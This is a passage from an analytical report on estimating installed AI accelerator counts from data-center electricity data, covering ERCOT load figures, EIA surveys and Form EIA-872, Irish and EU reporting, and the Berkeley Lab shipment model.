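ERCOT's April queue report gives a third total, 5.9 GW of operating load. For this category, which it calls "Observed Energized", ERCOT adds up the highest demand each site has ever reached, even if the sites peaked in different months. The total is therefore about 50% larger than the March figure, even though ERCOT describes the monthly total as the approved load it believes is operating.

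Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the all-time total alongside the 3.2 GW that ERCOT lists as approved but not yet operational. The two figures add up to 9.1 GW, almost exactly the total approved capacity in March. If the 3.2 GW consisted only of sites that had not opened, the operating sites would have used nearly all of their approved capacity at their peaks, which would be hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The 3.2 GW therefore probably includes unused capacity at sites that are already running, not just new data centers about to open.

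Old demand peaks can also mislead when a site used to be a cryptocurrency mine. Rosenberg and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency companies in Texas have begun converting their mines into cloud data centers. The record demand at such a site may come from mining machines that the owner has since removed.

Rosenberg and colleagues also estimate "coincident" peak demand, which is what data centers draw when the whole grid is busiest. They calculate it from the hours between 4 and 6 pm on summer weekdays, and it is different from ERCOT's simultaneous total. Their estimate for 2025 is 2.8 GW, slightly below the data centers' average of 2.9 GW for the year. Some sites therefore seem to cut back during those hours, probably including cryptocurrency mines, which can stop work more easily than a cloud service can. A figure for the grid's peak hours can miss equipment that its owner has turned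 down for the afternoon.

### How many chips a reading allows

A meter reading can set a lower and an upper limit on the number of chips at a site. Start with a site where all the IT equipment is for AI and every accelerator is an H100. At any moment, each chip and its supporting equipment draw at least their idle power and at most their full power. If N is the number of chips, then:

N × idle power per chip ≤ metered demand ≤ N × full power per chip

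Dividing by the power per chip gives the two limits:

Floor = metered demand ÷ full power per chip

Ceiling = metered demand ÷ idle power per chip

Metered demand includes cooling and electrical losses, so the power per chip has to include them too. An H100 with its share of the server and other IT equipment has a rated power of 1,454 W. At a PUE of 1.2, that becomes 1,745 W at the meter.

Suppose the site has a 100 MW connection and its highest reading is 45 MW, in the middle of the Texas range. To draw that much power, the site must have at least 45 MW ÷ 1,745 W, or about 25,800 chips.

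The ceiling assumes that every chip was idle at the time. If idle power is 20% of rated power, as in Smith and colleagues' main case, each chip accounts for 349 W and the ceiling is about 129,000 chips. If it is 30%, as in their sensitivity case, each chip accounts for 523 W and the ceiling falls to 86,000.

The ceiling is thus five times the floor in the first case and 3.3 times in the second. This ratio depends only on the idle share, so a more accurate meter would not reduce it.

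Other readings from the same meter can narrow the estimate, because the inequality holds at every moment. The highest reading gives the highest floor, and lower readings give lower ceilings. The table is based on the assumptions that the site averaged 36 MW (a load factor of 80%) and that its demand never stayed below 25 MW for long.

| Reading | Limit | Idle power at 20% | Idle power at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
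| Highest, 45 MW | At least | 25,800 chips | 25,800 chips |
| Highest, 45 MW | At most | 129,000 chips | 86,000 chips |
| Average, 36 MW | At most | 103,000 chips | 68,800 chips |
| Lowest sustained, 25 MW | At most | 71,600 chips | 47,800 chips |

At 30% idle power, interval data narrows the range to 25,800–47,800 chips, a factor of less than two. An annual electricity bill would give only the average, which is enough to calculate the 68,800 ceiling but gives a lower floor of 20,600.

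The lowest reading needs checking because a site that switches to backup generators can draw almost no grid power while its servers keep running. An analyst who divided that reading by idle power would conclude that the site had hardly any chips. Data Center Frontier reports that ERCOT identified four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3.2 GW during a voltage disturbance. The readings also have to come from a period when the number of chips was stable, which makes the method harder to use during ramp-up.

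The approved connection gives another upper limit, which is 57,300 H100s at full rated power, or about 69,000 if the owner installed 20% more. Both are well below the 129,000 and 86,000 calculated from peak demand and idle power. The connection is a less certain limit, since an owner could add on-site generation or install still more chips and restrict their power. But few companies would buy 129,000 H100s they could not run near full power.

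If no server at the site draws more than the measured peak of 8.76 kW that Newkirk and colleagues reported, the minimum rises from 25,800 to about 30,000 chips. A higher PUE lowers the minimum because more of the 45 MW goes to cooling and losses. At a PUE of 1.4, the original 25,800 falls to 22,100.

Chip type affects the estimate more. If the site had GB200 racks, the same peak demand would require at least 18,000 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the minimum would be about 45,000 H100-equivalents.

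These floors hold only if the load is known to be AI. If ordinary cloud servers could account for the full 45 MW, the reading is consistent with a site that has no accelerators. The ceiling holds either way, because other equipment only reduces the power available to accelerators.

Growth in metered demand does not reliably indicate growth in installed chips either. If idle power is 20% of full power, a fixed stock of 30,000 H100s could draw between 10.5 MW and 52 MW at the meter, depending on how heavily the chips are used. If the site's daily peak rose from 20 MW to 30 MW, as it would on a 100 MW connection that followed the Texas average, the owner might have added thousands of chips or used the existing ones more heavily.

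## Government surveys and official statistics

Few analysts see meter readings from individual data centers, but American utilities report their total sales to the EIA every year on Form EIA-861. The form divides customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation classes. Data centers have no class of their own, and most count as commercial customers, along with offices, shops, hospitals and schools. A utility that sorts customers by size may put a very large data center in the industrial class.

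The agency's other power statistics don't fill this gap. According to EIA (2025), its ten electric power surveys all go to companies that produce, deliver or sell electricity, not to the customers who use it.

The EIA therefore has to model data centers for its own long-term outlook. Its *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) puts servers at about 7% of commercial electricity use in 2025. Commercial customers buy a little over a third of American electricity, so this is roughly 100 TWh. Smith and colleagues estimate that all data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, which implies about 134 TWh for IT equipment at an average PUE of 1.43. Storage and networking explain part of the difference, since the EIA's figure covers only servers, but that figure is also for a later year and should therefore be higher. Both numbers come from models, and sales data can't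 show which is closer to actual use.

The EIA's projections also suggest that counting data center buildings would miss a good deal of equipment. In its high-electricity-demand case, standalone data centers account for 581 of the 818 TWh that servers use in 2050. The other 29% goes to server rooms in buildings with another main purpose.

### What Virginia's commercial sales can show

Commercial sales are still useful where data centers are large enough to dominate their growth. A research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) cites EIA findings that growth in commercial demand from 2019 to 2023 was concentrated in a few states, such as Virginia and Texas, while other states had flat or falling demand. By the EIA's count, Virginia's commercial sales rose by about 14 TWh, the most of any state, while total commercial sales in the 40 states with the least growth fell by about 3%.

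An analyst can estimate data center growth by subtracting what would have happened without it:

Data center growth = growth in commercial sales − growth in other commercial demand

Suppose Virginia's other commercial customers used 40 TWh in 2019. If their demand fell by 3%, as in the 40 states, data centers must have added about 15 TWh. If it grew by 5%, data centers added 12 TWh. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 1.4 to 1.7 GW of extra average demand.

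This range is fairly narrow because Virginia is an unusually favorable case. In a state whose commercial sales had grown by only 1 TWh, the same uncertainty of about 3 TWh would be larger than the growth itself.

Other causes of growth include hot summers, new offices and shops, and a switch from gas to electric heating. Remote work probably reduced commercial sales after 2019. Utilities can also move customers from one class to another, which changes commercial sales without changing anyone's electricity use. Comparing Virginia with neighboring states would help remove the effects of weather, but not those of a change in how one utility classifies its customers.

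Texas is a harder case because cryptocurrency mines also contributed to its growth. National totals are harder still. *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reports that the EIA expects American electricity use to rise 2% in both 2026 and 2027 and attributes the growth to manufacturing as well as data centers. Commercial sales exclude most factories, which is a good reason to prefer them to total sales.

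The Virginia estimate measures data center growth and provides very little information about AI. If all the extra demand had come from H100s running as intensively as in the most demanding training job that Newkirk and colleagues studied, there would have been 1.0 to 1.3 million of them at a PUE of 1.2. That isn't credible, since Nvidia did not ship H100s in quantity until late in the period. Most of the growth must have come from ordinary cloud computing. Growth since 2023 probably includes much more AI, but the electricity sales figures don't separate AI from other computing.

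### The 2026 pilots

The EIA has started to survey data centers directly to separate them from other customers. On March 25, 2026, it launched three voluntary pilots, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and said it would request data from each on at least one site (EIA, 2026).

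The questions cover energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling systems. A letter from the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, to Senator Elizabeth Warren gives more detail. EIA (2026) lists annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, type of data center, year of construction, floor area and PUE. To save companies time, the agency asks each site only some of the questions, depending on its location.

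This design works for testing questions but not for estimating a total. A company with 40 data centers in Northern Virginia can report on just one, the same as a company that owns only one. If companies choose the site themselves, they may pick one with good records or a low PUE. And because the questions vary by location, the EIA may not be able to compare, say, server metrics in Texas with those in Virginia.

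Abbey seems to have had modest expectations for the pilots. He called them a "data exploration exercise", according to the reporter Laila Kearney, and hoped to assemble a "patchwork quilt" of findings before launching a regular survey. In the letter to Warren, he wrote that the results would not be official government statistics, although the EIA could use them in research reports. He also planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30, 2026.

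Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (late November 2026) found no published results from the pilots. Even a response rate would be useful, because it would show how much an analyst could trust a voluntary survey on this subject.

### From a voluntary survey to Form EIA-872

On the day the pilots began, Warren and her fellow senator Josh Hawley urged the EIA to make reporting mandatory and annual. In their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), they asked for hourly, annual and peak consumption. They also asked for separate figures for the energy used by AI servers and by general cloud computing, which would be more useful for estimating compute than anything in the pilots.

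The senators argued that the EIA already had the legal power to do this. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to give the agency the information it prescribes. Abbey replied on April 9 that the EIA planned to develop a mandatory survey once it had evaluated the pilots, but he did not commit to the split between AI and cloud computing. A week later the senators announced the reply in a press release titled *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The title overstated the reply, which set out a plan but imposed no requirement.

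The EIA had reason to be careful about procedure. In 2024 it used emergency authority to begin a survey of cryptocurrency mines, then halted it after two mining companies sued. Ordinarily, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval before it collects data. This process takes several months, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The EIA took that step for data centers on November 27, 2026, when it proposed the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, or Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News gives the main terms:

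| Term | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Data centers with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity |
| Expected respondents | 1,400 |
| Time per response | About 8.7 hours |
| Frequency | Annual, with the first survey in 2027 |
| Period covered | The previous year |
| Publication | Aggregates only |
| Public comments | Until January 26, 2027 |

The threshold is low enough for almost any estimate of AI compute. By the earlier conversion, 1 MW of IT power supports about 690 H100s, so a site below the threshold has very few chips compared with a large AI data center. The definition of a facility includes clearly marked parts of buildings as well as dedicated buildings, so large server rooms in other buildings should count. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also has to report, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

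If the 1,400 respondents used all of the 192 TWh, they would draw an average of about 16 MW each. Many would draw much less, while a few AI campuses would draw hundreds of megawatts. Missing a handful of the largest sites could therefore distort the national total far more than missing hundreds of small ones.

It therefore matters whether companies have to answer. The EIA did not state in its notice whether the survey would be mandatory, despite what Abbey had told the senators, and it did not include the questions. The proposal still needs approval from the White House budget office.

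The survey will be slow even if everything goes to plan, because companies would report their 2026 energy use during 2027 and the EIA would then have to check and publish it. Annual energy use also understates the equipment installed by the end of the year when a fleet is growing. If a fleet of accelerators doubled at a steady rate between January and December, its average size over the year would be only three-quarters of its size at the end. To estimate installed compute, analysts would need to know what equipment was in place on a stated date.

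### New reporting rules in Congress

Congress passed a bill on December 1, 2026, that requires the EIA to add computational loads to Form EIA-861, 商傳媒 reports. Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, calls it the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. If utilities have to list their sales to computing sites separately, analysts will no longer need to infer data center growth from commercial sales, as in the Virginia example. But if the new category combines AI with ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, the AI share will still be unknown.

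商傳媒 also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, has approved a proposal for a registry of large loads. Utilities would have to report customers of 50 MW or more, including in PJM, the grid region that contains Northern Virginia. The EIA could use such a registry to check whether the largest data centers had answered its survey.

A more demanding bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, is at a much earlier stage. Virginia representative Eugene Vindman introduced it in October, and it would make the EIA publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including their owners and energy use. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, reports that companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. For estimating compute, knowing who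 owns each data center would be a substantial improvement over having only aggregates, because it helps identify the chips.

### Ireland's meters and the European Union's database

Two official systems in Europe show what the American proposals could achieve. Ireland's Central Statistics Office identifies which electricity meters belong to data centers, adds up their readings and publishes the total for each quarter. Irish data centers used 6,969 GWh in 2024, 10% more than in 2023. That was 22% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015.

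This series is measured, which makes it better evidence than any national figure for the United States. It doesn't depend on companies answering a questionnaire or on a model of server shipments. The figures are quarterly, so they also show growth within a year.

But the office publishes only totals, not figures for named sites, and the totals don't distinguish AI from other computing. Irish data centers drew about 0.8 GW on average in 2024. Each percentage point of that demand could run about 6,000 H100s in heavy training, at a PUE of 1.2. An AI share of 50% would therefore imply about 270,000 more chips than a share of 5%, and more precise meter readings wouldn't show which share is right. Much of the growth in demand since 2015 also came before the H100 existed.

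The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report on data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 340 H100s. The first reports were due by September 15, 2024, and from 2025 the annual deadline is May 15. Operators report their installed IT power, total energy consumption and the energy used by IT equipment, along with figures on water, waste heat, servers and storage. The European Commission keeps reports from individual sites confidential and publishes aggregates for each country and for the Union.

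Installed IT power is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how busy the servers are. An analyst who also has IT energy can calculate the average share of rated power the servers use, which meter readings alone can't show. The scheme also includes a measure of server capacity, but it relies on a benchmark for general-purpose processors, so it is a poor guide to accelerators.

| | Irish series | EU scheme | Proposed EIA-872 |
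|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Electricity meters | Operators | Operators |
| Minimum size | – | 500 kW of installed IT power | 1 MW of IT design capacity |
| Frequency | Quarterly | Annual | Annual |
| Installed IT power | No | Yes | Not yet known |
| AI share | No | No | Not yet known |
| Figures for individual sites | Not published | Confidential | Not published |

The main weakness of the European scheme is that many operators did not report in the first round, so its early totals are too low by an amount that is hard to estimate. If the missing sites are mostly small, the effect on compute estimates is minor, but omitting a hyperscale campus would make them much too low. Ireland has much less of this problem because its statistics office only has to identify which electricity meters belong to data centers.

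Form EIA-872 would resemble the European scheme, while a separate category on Form EIA-861 would resemble the Irish series. There is a good case for having both, because operators know what equipment they have and utilities can report without needing operators to respond. A difference between the two totals would mean either that some operators had not reported or that data centers were using power that utilities had not sold them.

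### Power that utilities do not sell

A data center that runs its own gas turbines can use far more electricity than it buys. The full calculation is:

Site consumption = utility sales + on-site generation − power sent to the grid

Utility sales figures include only the first of these terms. The EIA collects data on generation from power plants and publishes a national figure for electricity that producers use themselves. But much of that electricity comes from factories, so it can't be attributed to data centers without knowing who owns each plant.

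xAI, the company behind the Colossus data center in Memphis, provides an example in neighboring Mississippi. A lawsuit covered in WIRED's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use* alleges that xAI ran gas turbines behind the meter at a data center there without a permit. The dispute concerns the permit, but the local utility's sales would also include none of the turbines' output.

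On-site power could become a large part of data centers' electricity supply. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that slow grid connections are leading developers to plan their own gas plants. If they built every plant they have announced next to an American data center, the emissions would equal 10% of those from the US power sector in 2025. The plants would generate more electricity than all American data centers used in 2024, unless they emitted more than about twice as much per megawatt-hour as the average power plant. Announced plants deserve the same skepticism as connection requests, and many developers intend to run them only until a grid connection is ready. But even a temporary plant can keep a site's electricity use out of sales data during the years when its compute is new.

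The missing power also likely runs better chips than average, because the developers most affected by grid delays are those building now. For example, if a region has 1,000 MW of facility power on the grid, all for H100s, and another 200 MW of on-site power for GB200 racks, utility sales would leave out 17% of the power. They would leave out 26% of the compute, because a GB200 site has 76% more compute per megawatt than an H100 site.

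### Questions that would improve a compute estimate

The EIA pilots include on-site generation, which would correct this error for the sites that respond. Kearney reports that the early questions also covered backup power supplies and their fuels. Backup generators add little to energy use because they run for only a few hours in most years, but their capacity roughly indicates how much load the operator wants to protect.

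The table compares the questions that matter most for compute with the topics that the EIA listed for its pilots.

| Question | What it would help to estimate | In the 2026 pilots? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators' share of IT power | The AI share | Not listed |
| Rated power of installed IT equipment | The number of chips, busy or idle | Not listed, though server metrics may cover part of it |
| Peak demand | The least equipment the site must have | Not listed |
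| On-site generation | Power missing from utility sales | Yes |
| PUE | Power for cooling and electrical losses | Yes |
| Year of construction | A rough guide to chip generation | Yes |

The pilots cover the smaller sources of error fairly well but appear to leave out the largest, the AI share. In the earlier regional error budget, knowing that share exactly would cut the range for 100 MW of facility power from a factor of ten to a factor of about 2.6.

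Suppose a data center reports that in one year it bought 350 GWh from its utility, generated another 88 GWh on site and had a PUE of 1.25. Its total of 438 GWh is an average of 50 MW, of which 40 MW went to IT equipment. If the analyst doesn't know what that equipment was, the site could have had anywhere from no accelerators to 138,000 H100s that were idle all year.

Suppose the operator also reports 60 MW of installed IT equipment at rated power, with 90% of it for AI. That leaves 54 MW for accelerators and their supporting equipment, enough for about 37,000 H100s. If the site used GB200 racks instead, it would hold about 26,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 65,000 H100s. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing the chip model. The date the operator installed the equipment would be a better clue than the building's year of construction, because owners often replace servers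 long before they replace a building.

The pilots' questions on cooling could also help identify sites with AI accelerators. GB200 racks need liquid cooling, whereas most ordinary servers use air, so a site with a lot of liquid cooling probably has recent accelerators. A lack of liquid cooling is weaker evidence that a site has none, because operators can cool H100 servers with air.

Maksimov wants Congress to require separate figures for IT equipment, cooling, power delivery and AI workloads, with training and inference reported separately. Maksimov says IT equipment can account for 60% to 95% of a data center's energy use, which corresponds to a PUE between about 1.7 and 1.05. Separating training from inference would help grid planners, because training can make demand jump or fall within a second. The split matters less for estimating installed compute, since the same accelerators can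 often do both jobs, and would mainly help an analyst judge how heavily the chips were used.

Companies would probably resist giving the government an exact count of their chips, which competitors would like to know. Accelerators' share of IT power is less sensitive, and the EIA could publish it as a national average without identifying any company. Multiplying that average by total installed IT power would give the country's AI capacity in megawatts, without assuming how busy the servers were.

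## The Berkeley Lab model of data-center electricity

Until the EIA's proposed survey produces results, the main national estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's model. The model starts with the servers and chips that companies have bought and calculates how much electricity this equipment uses, which is the reverse of the methods described so far.

The current version of the model dates from December 2024, when Arman Shehabi, Smith and eight colleagues published the report that Congress had asked for. They estimated that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, up from about 60 TWh a year between 2014 and 2016, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. In June 2026, Smith and colleagues published an update, which gives 192 TWh for 2024 and a central projection of 649 TWh for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Neither report's totals include cryptocurrency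 mining.

The 192 TWh estimate is at the low end of what the researchers had expected for 2024, mainly because market analysts had lowered their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. The researchers had also changed their assumptions about AI server utilization during inference. So the estimate fell without any new measurement of national electricity use.

Counting equipment does avoid the problem of duplicate connection requests, because a developer buys only one set of servers for each campus.

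### From shipments to installed servers

Two market research companies, the International Data Corporation (IDC) and Omdia, supply most of the shipment data. According to IDC, in 2024 American data centers received 5.9 million servers of all kinds and just over 7 million AI accelerators. GPUs made up 73% of the accelerators, and the rest were application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a narrow purpose, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Meta's MTIA. The 2024 report had counted only GPUs.

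The model calculates power per server, so Smith and colleagues assign the chips to servers. They use separate categories for servers with two, four and eight GPUs, and a single average type for ASICs, with six chips per server until 2025 and five from 2026. They count a GB200 NVL72 rack as 18 servers with four GPUs each. AI servers without accelerators have their own category. Estimated shipments of accelerated servers rise from over 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030.

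The researchers then turn yearly shipments into a stock:

Installed base = last year's installed base + shipments − retirements

Accelerated servers stay in service for five years, so those installed at the end of 2024 are the ones shipped from 2020 to 2024. They number 4.2 million, out of 30.9 million servers in total.

The five-year lifetime matches what IDC and Omdia report for today's servers, but the evidence is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite industry statements that some AI chips last only one to three years, and Google's claim that its eight-year-old TPUs are still fully in use. A four-year lifetime would have made little difference to the 2024 figure, because it would have removed only the servers shipped in 2020, before GPU shipments took off. For 2030, it reduces the number of AI servers from nearly 19 million to 16 million, because it removes those shipped in 2026.

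The formula also counts a full year's shipments as installed by December 31. If companies shipped accelerators evenly through 2024 and took three months to install them, as Epoch AI assumes, about 1.8 million of the 7 million were not yet running at the end of the year.

### From rated power to annual electricity

Servers rarely draw their rated power, so the researchers estimate an average for the whole year. They treat each AI server as either working or idle:

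Average power = (operational power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Operational power is what a server draws while working. In the 2024 report, it is 70% of rated power for AI servers, slightly below the 74% that eight-H100 servers averaged in training tests, because some commercial jobs don't use the hardware fully. Idle power is 20% of rated power. Utilization is a server's average computing activity as a share of its maximum. In the update, it is 80% for training and reaches 20% for inference by 2030.

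An eight-H100 server has a rated power of 10.2 kW, so it draws 7.14 kW while working and 2.04 kW while idle. Its average power is:

Training: (7.14 kW × 0.8) + (2.04 kW × 0.2) = 6.12 kW

Inference: (7.14 kW × 0.2) + (2.04 kW × 0.8) = 3.06 kW

The same server therefore uses twice as much electricity in a year of training as in a year of inference. The inference server uses more than half of its electricity while idle, so idle power has a large effect on the national total.

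To get annual electricity use, the model multiplies average power per server by the number of servers and the 8,760 hours in a year. It then adds the electricity used by storage and networking equipment and multiplies the total by PUE. The average PUE for 2024 is 1.145 for facilities with AI equipment and 1.45 for all data centers. The training server in the example would use about 54 MWh a year, or 61 MWh with cooling and losses.

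These PUE values come from simulations of cooling systems in different climates, not from utility bills. The simulations assume that the systems operate as designed, but according to the 2024 report, they rarely do. Real PUEs are probably somewhat higher, in which case the estimated electricity total is too low.

### The evidence on idle power and utilization

The 20% figure for idle power comes from the Brookhaven test, a good measurement of one machine in a laboratory. Commercial operators may change a server's power settings so that it can respond quickly, which makes it draw more power between requests. Some industry experts suggested to Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50% of rated power in AI data centers, especially where users expect fast answers. A hardware architect at a major chip company supported the 20% figure but did not confirm that it would hold when customers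 ran the servers.

The evidence for utilization is weaker still. The 2024 report assumed 40% for inference, based on conversations with experts. For the update, other experts told the researchers that this was much too high. Companies have to install enough servers for the busiest hours, and much of that equipment is little used the rest of the time. The researchers now assume that inference servers have about the same utilization as ordinary servers in companies' own data centers. Several experts agreed with this, but nobody has published measurements that could confirm it.

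Lowering utilization from 40% to 20% reduces an inference server's average power from 40% of its rated power to 30%. A given amount of electricity then corresponds to a third more chips.

Another input to the model is the share of the work that is training. Smith and colleagues assume, using information from Omdia, that training accounted for about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will fall to about 20% by 2030. Eighteen months earlier, the researchers had expected training to overtake inference by 2028 and to use 50–53% of AI servers' electricity. That is a large reversal in a short time, and neither set of figures comes from measurements at data centers.

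### The compute estimate inside the model

The model estimates installed compute before it estimates electricity use. The 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024 went into a little over 1.5 million servers, an average of between four and five per server. If older servers hold about as many, the 4.2 million servers installed at the end of 2024 had about 20 million accelerators.

Berkeley Lab's count of 20 million chips is about as many as Epoch AI later counted worldwide, so the two counts probably don't cover the same products. The Berkeley Lab figures include smaller GPUs, such as Nvidia's A2 and L4, that go into servers with about a third of the rated power of an eight-H100 server. Treating all 20 million chips as H100s would greatly overstate the compute.

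The researchers calculated the model's electricity total by multiplying this chip count by the power each chip uses. Dividing the total by the same power therefore returns the original count and can't provide an independent check on it.

The 2030 projection shows the circularity. AI servers account for 55% of the projected 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh, an average of 41 GW. In the model, most types of AI server draw around 2 kW on average by then. Dividing 41 GW by 2 kW gives about 20 million servers, close to the nearly 19 million that the researchers started with. The small difference comes from rounding the power per server. This calculation recovers the model's own input, a forecast that rests on IDC's shipment figures, and would do so equally well if that forecast were wrong by a factor of two.

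If the analyst divided by rated power instead of average power, the result would be about 7 million servers rather than 19 million. The results differ because of the assumptions about how hard the servers work, and neither is independent evidence of how many servers there are.

The same problem affects any estimate that treats the 192 TWh as a meter reading. Suppose IDC had counted 20% too many accelerators. The model would overstate AI electricity by about 20%, and an analyst who converted that electricity back into chips would get the same inflated count. The electricity and chip figures would agree because one was calculated from the other, so their agreement would not verify the chip count.

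A metered national total of data-center electricity use would give the researchers an independent check on their calculated figure. The two could still match if errors in the model canceled out, for example if it included too many chips but too little idle power.

### Chips per terawatt-hour

The model's formula is still useful for converting electricity totals that do come from meters, like Ireland's. An annual total includes idle hours, so the divisor is average power:

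Chips = annual server electricity ÷ (8,760 hours × rated power per chip × average share of rated power)

One terawatt-hour over a year is an average of 114 MW. An H100 accounts for 1,275 W of its server's rated power. The table shows how many H100s would use 1 TWh in a year, counting only the servers themselves.

| Assumption | Average share of rated power | Average power per H100 | H100s per TWh |
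|---|---|---|---|
| All training, 80% utilization | 60% | 765 W | 149,000 |
| All inference, 20% utilization | 30% | 383 W | 298,000 |
| All inference, 40% utilization (2024 report) | 40% | 510 W | 224,000 |
| All inference, 30% utilization and 30% idle power | 42% | 536 W | 213,000 |
| All inference, 20% utilization and 50% idle power | 54% | 689 W | 166,000 |

With the update's main values, 1 TWh corresponds to 149,000 H100s if all are training and 298,000 if all are doing inference. Dividing by rated power would give only 90,000, which is too low in every case.

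The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the disputed figure for idle power. If idle servers draw 50% of their rated power, an inference chip uses almost as much electricity as a training chip, so the analyst hardly needs to know what work the chips were doing. If they draw 20%, the estimate changes by a factor of two depending on whether the chips were used for training or inference.

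The 70% assumed for operational power matters less. The 2024 report allowed for 60% to 80%, which gives 132,000 to 172,000 chips for training and 280,000 to 320,000 for inference.

With newer chips, at 132 kW per GB200 NVL72 rack, 1 TWh would run about 104,000 chips in training or 208,000 in inference, equivalent to roughly 260,000 or 520,000 H100s. The 70% and 20% figures both come from tests of H100 servers, so they are less certain to apply to these racks.

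Metered electricity also includes cooling and equipment outside the servers. With a PUE of 1.145 and the earlier IT overhead of 1.14, about 77% of a data center's electricity reaches its AI servers. One metered terawatt-hour at an AI site therefore corresponds to between 114,000 and 229,000 H100s.

To apply this to a whole country, the analyst needs AI's share of data center electricity. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts it at 15–25% in the United States. If Ireland had the same share in 2024, AI used 1.0 to 1.7 TWh there, enough for about 120,000 to 400,000 H100s. This estimate applies a guessed share to Ireland's measured data center total, so it doesn't depend on estimates of chip shipments.

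For the United States, the same calculation gives 29 to 48 TWh for AI in 2024, or the electricity used by 3.3 million to 11 million H100s. Unlike the Irish calculation, it starts from a total, 192 TWh, that already depends on IDC's shipment data.

### How reliable the shipment counts are

IDC and its competitors infer the number of chips from revenue and average prices, as Epoch AI does. They also draw on manufacturers' production plans, capital spending and the output of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. If an analyst sets the average price 10% too low, the estimated number of chips will be about 11% too high.

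ASICs are harder to count than GPUs because they have no market price, and manufacturers usually report custom-chip revenue as a single sum. IDC estimates ASIC shipments only for the whole world, and uses the same number for the United States. Smith and colleagues keep this assumption in their main case because they found no data on how many are abroad. However, Google sells computing time on TPUs in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. If a fifth of the ASICs shipped in 2024 went to other countries, the American total would be about 380,000 accelerators, or 5%, too high.

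That error is fairly small, but ASIC counts have other problems. Omdia forecasts many more ASIC shipments than IDC, possibly because it includes some chips that are not for AI. The chips also differ a good deal. IDC's ASIC total for 2024 consists mainly of Google TPUs and Meta's MTIA chips, in nearly equal numbers according to Omdia. But Smith and colleagues list only servers with Google's or Amazon's chips as the basis for their ASIC power figure. If Meta's servers draw much more or less power than those, the average for this category is wrong.

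Shipment forecasts are much less certain than data on past shipments. IDC cut its forecast of GPU and ASIC shipments in 2030 by as much as half between earlier and more recent data releases, though expected revenue rose substantially over part of the same period. IDC now expects companies to buy fewer chips but more powerful and expensive ones, so the lower chip count alone doesn't imply a collapse in demand.

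The meaning of "one GPU" in the forecast has also changed. IDC can't know the details of chips that will go on sale in 2029, so it counts future high-end GPUs as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, based on the amount of silicon in each. A GPU with twice as much silicon as a B300 counts as two. Silicon supply currently limits production, which makes it easier to forecast than the number of finished products.

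This approach works better for electricity than for compute. Power rises roughly with the amount of silicon, so the electricity estimate can be about right even if the number of finished chips is wrong. But computing speed can increase much faster than power, so the 19 million accelerators that the model projects will ship in 2030 could perform far more operations than 19 million B300s. The model doesn't estimate how many more.

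The lab has overestimated server power by extrapolating before. For its 2016 report, it assumed that the power of the largest conventional servers would grow 7% a year, reaching 20 kW by 2020. In its 2024 report, it replaced that figure with 10 kW, in line with the most powerful conventional servers on the market.

### Why electricity can grow without more chips

Smith and colleagues test their projection for 2030 by changing a few assumptions at a time:

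| Scenario | Change from the main case | Electricity in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | – | 649 TWh | – |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and ASICs shipped | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more ASICs shipped | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization at 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
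| All low values together | – | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| All high values together | – | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

High Inference Energy has the largest effect of any single scenario, even though the number of chips stays the same. The average power of an eight-H100 server rises 40%, from 3.06 kW to 4.28 kW. Idle power accounts for more than half of this increase, because the server still spends most of its time idle.

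Training servers' power use changes very little, so the average power of all AI servers rises by less than 40%. With training at 20% of the work, average utilization across all AI servers rises from 32% to 40%, and average power rises from 36% to 46% of rated power. This is a 28% increase in power, the same as Smith and colleagues report.

AI servers use about 55% of all data center electricity in the Reference Case. Their own use rises from about 357 TWh to 461 TWh in the other scenario, while ordinary servers and storage are the same in both. Cooling and electrical losses bring the total increase to 133 TWh, or 20.6%. The researchers leave the need for grid connections unchanged at 148 GW because the equipment is the same. Average use of those connections would rise from the assumed 50% to about 60%.

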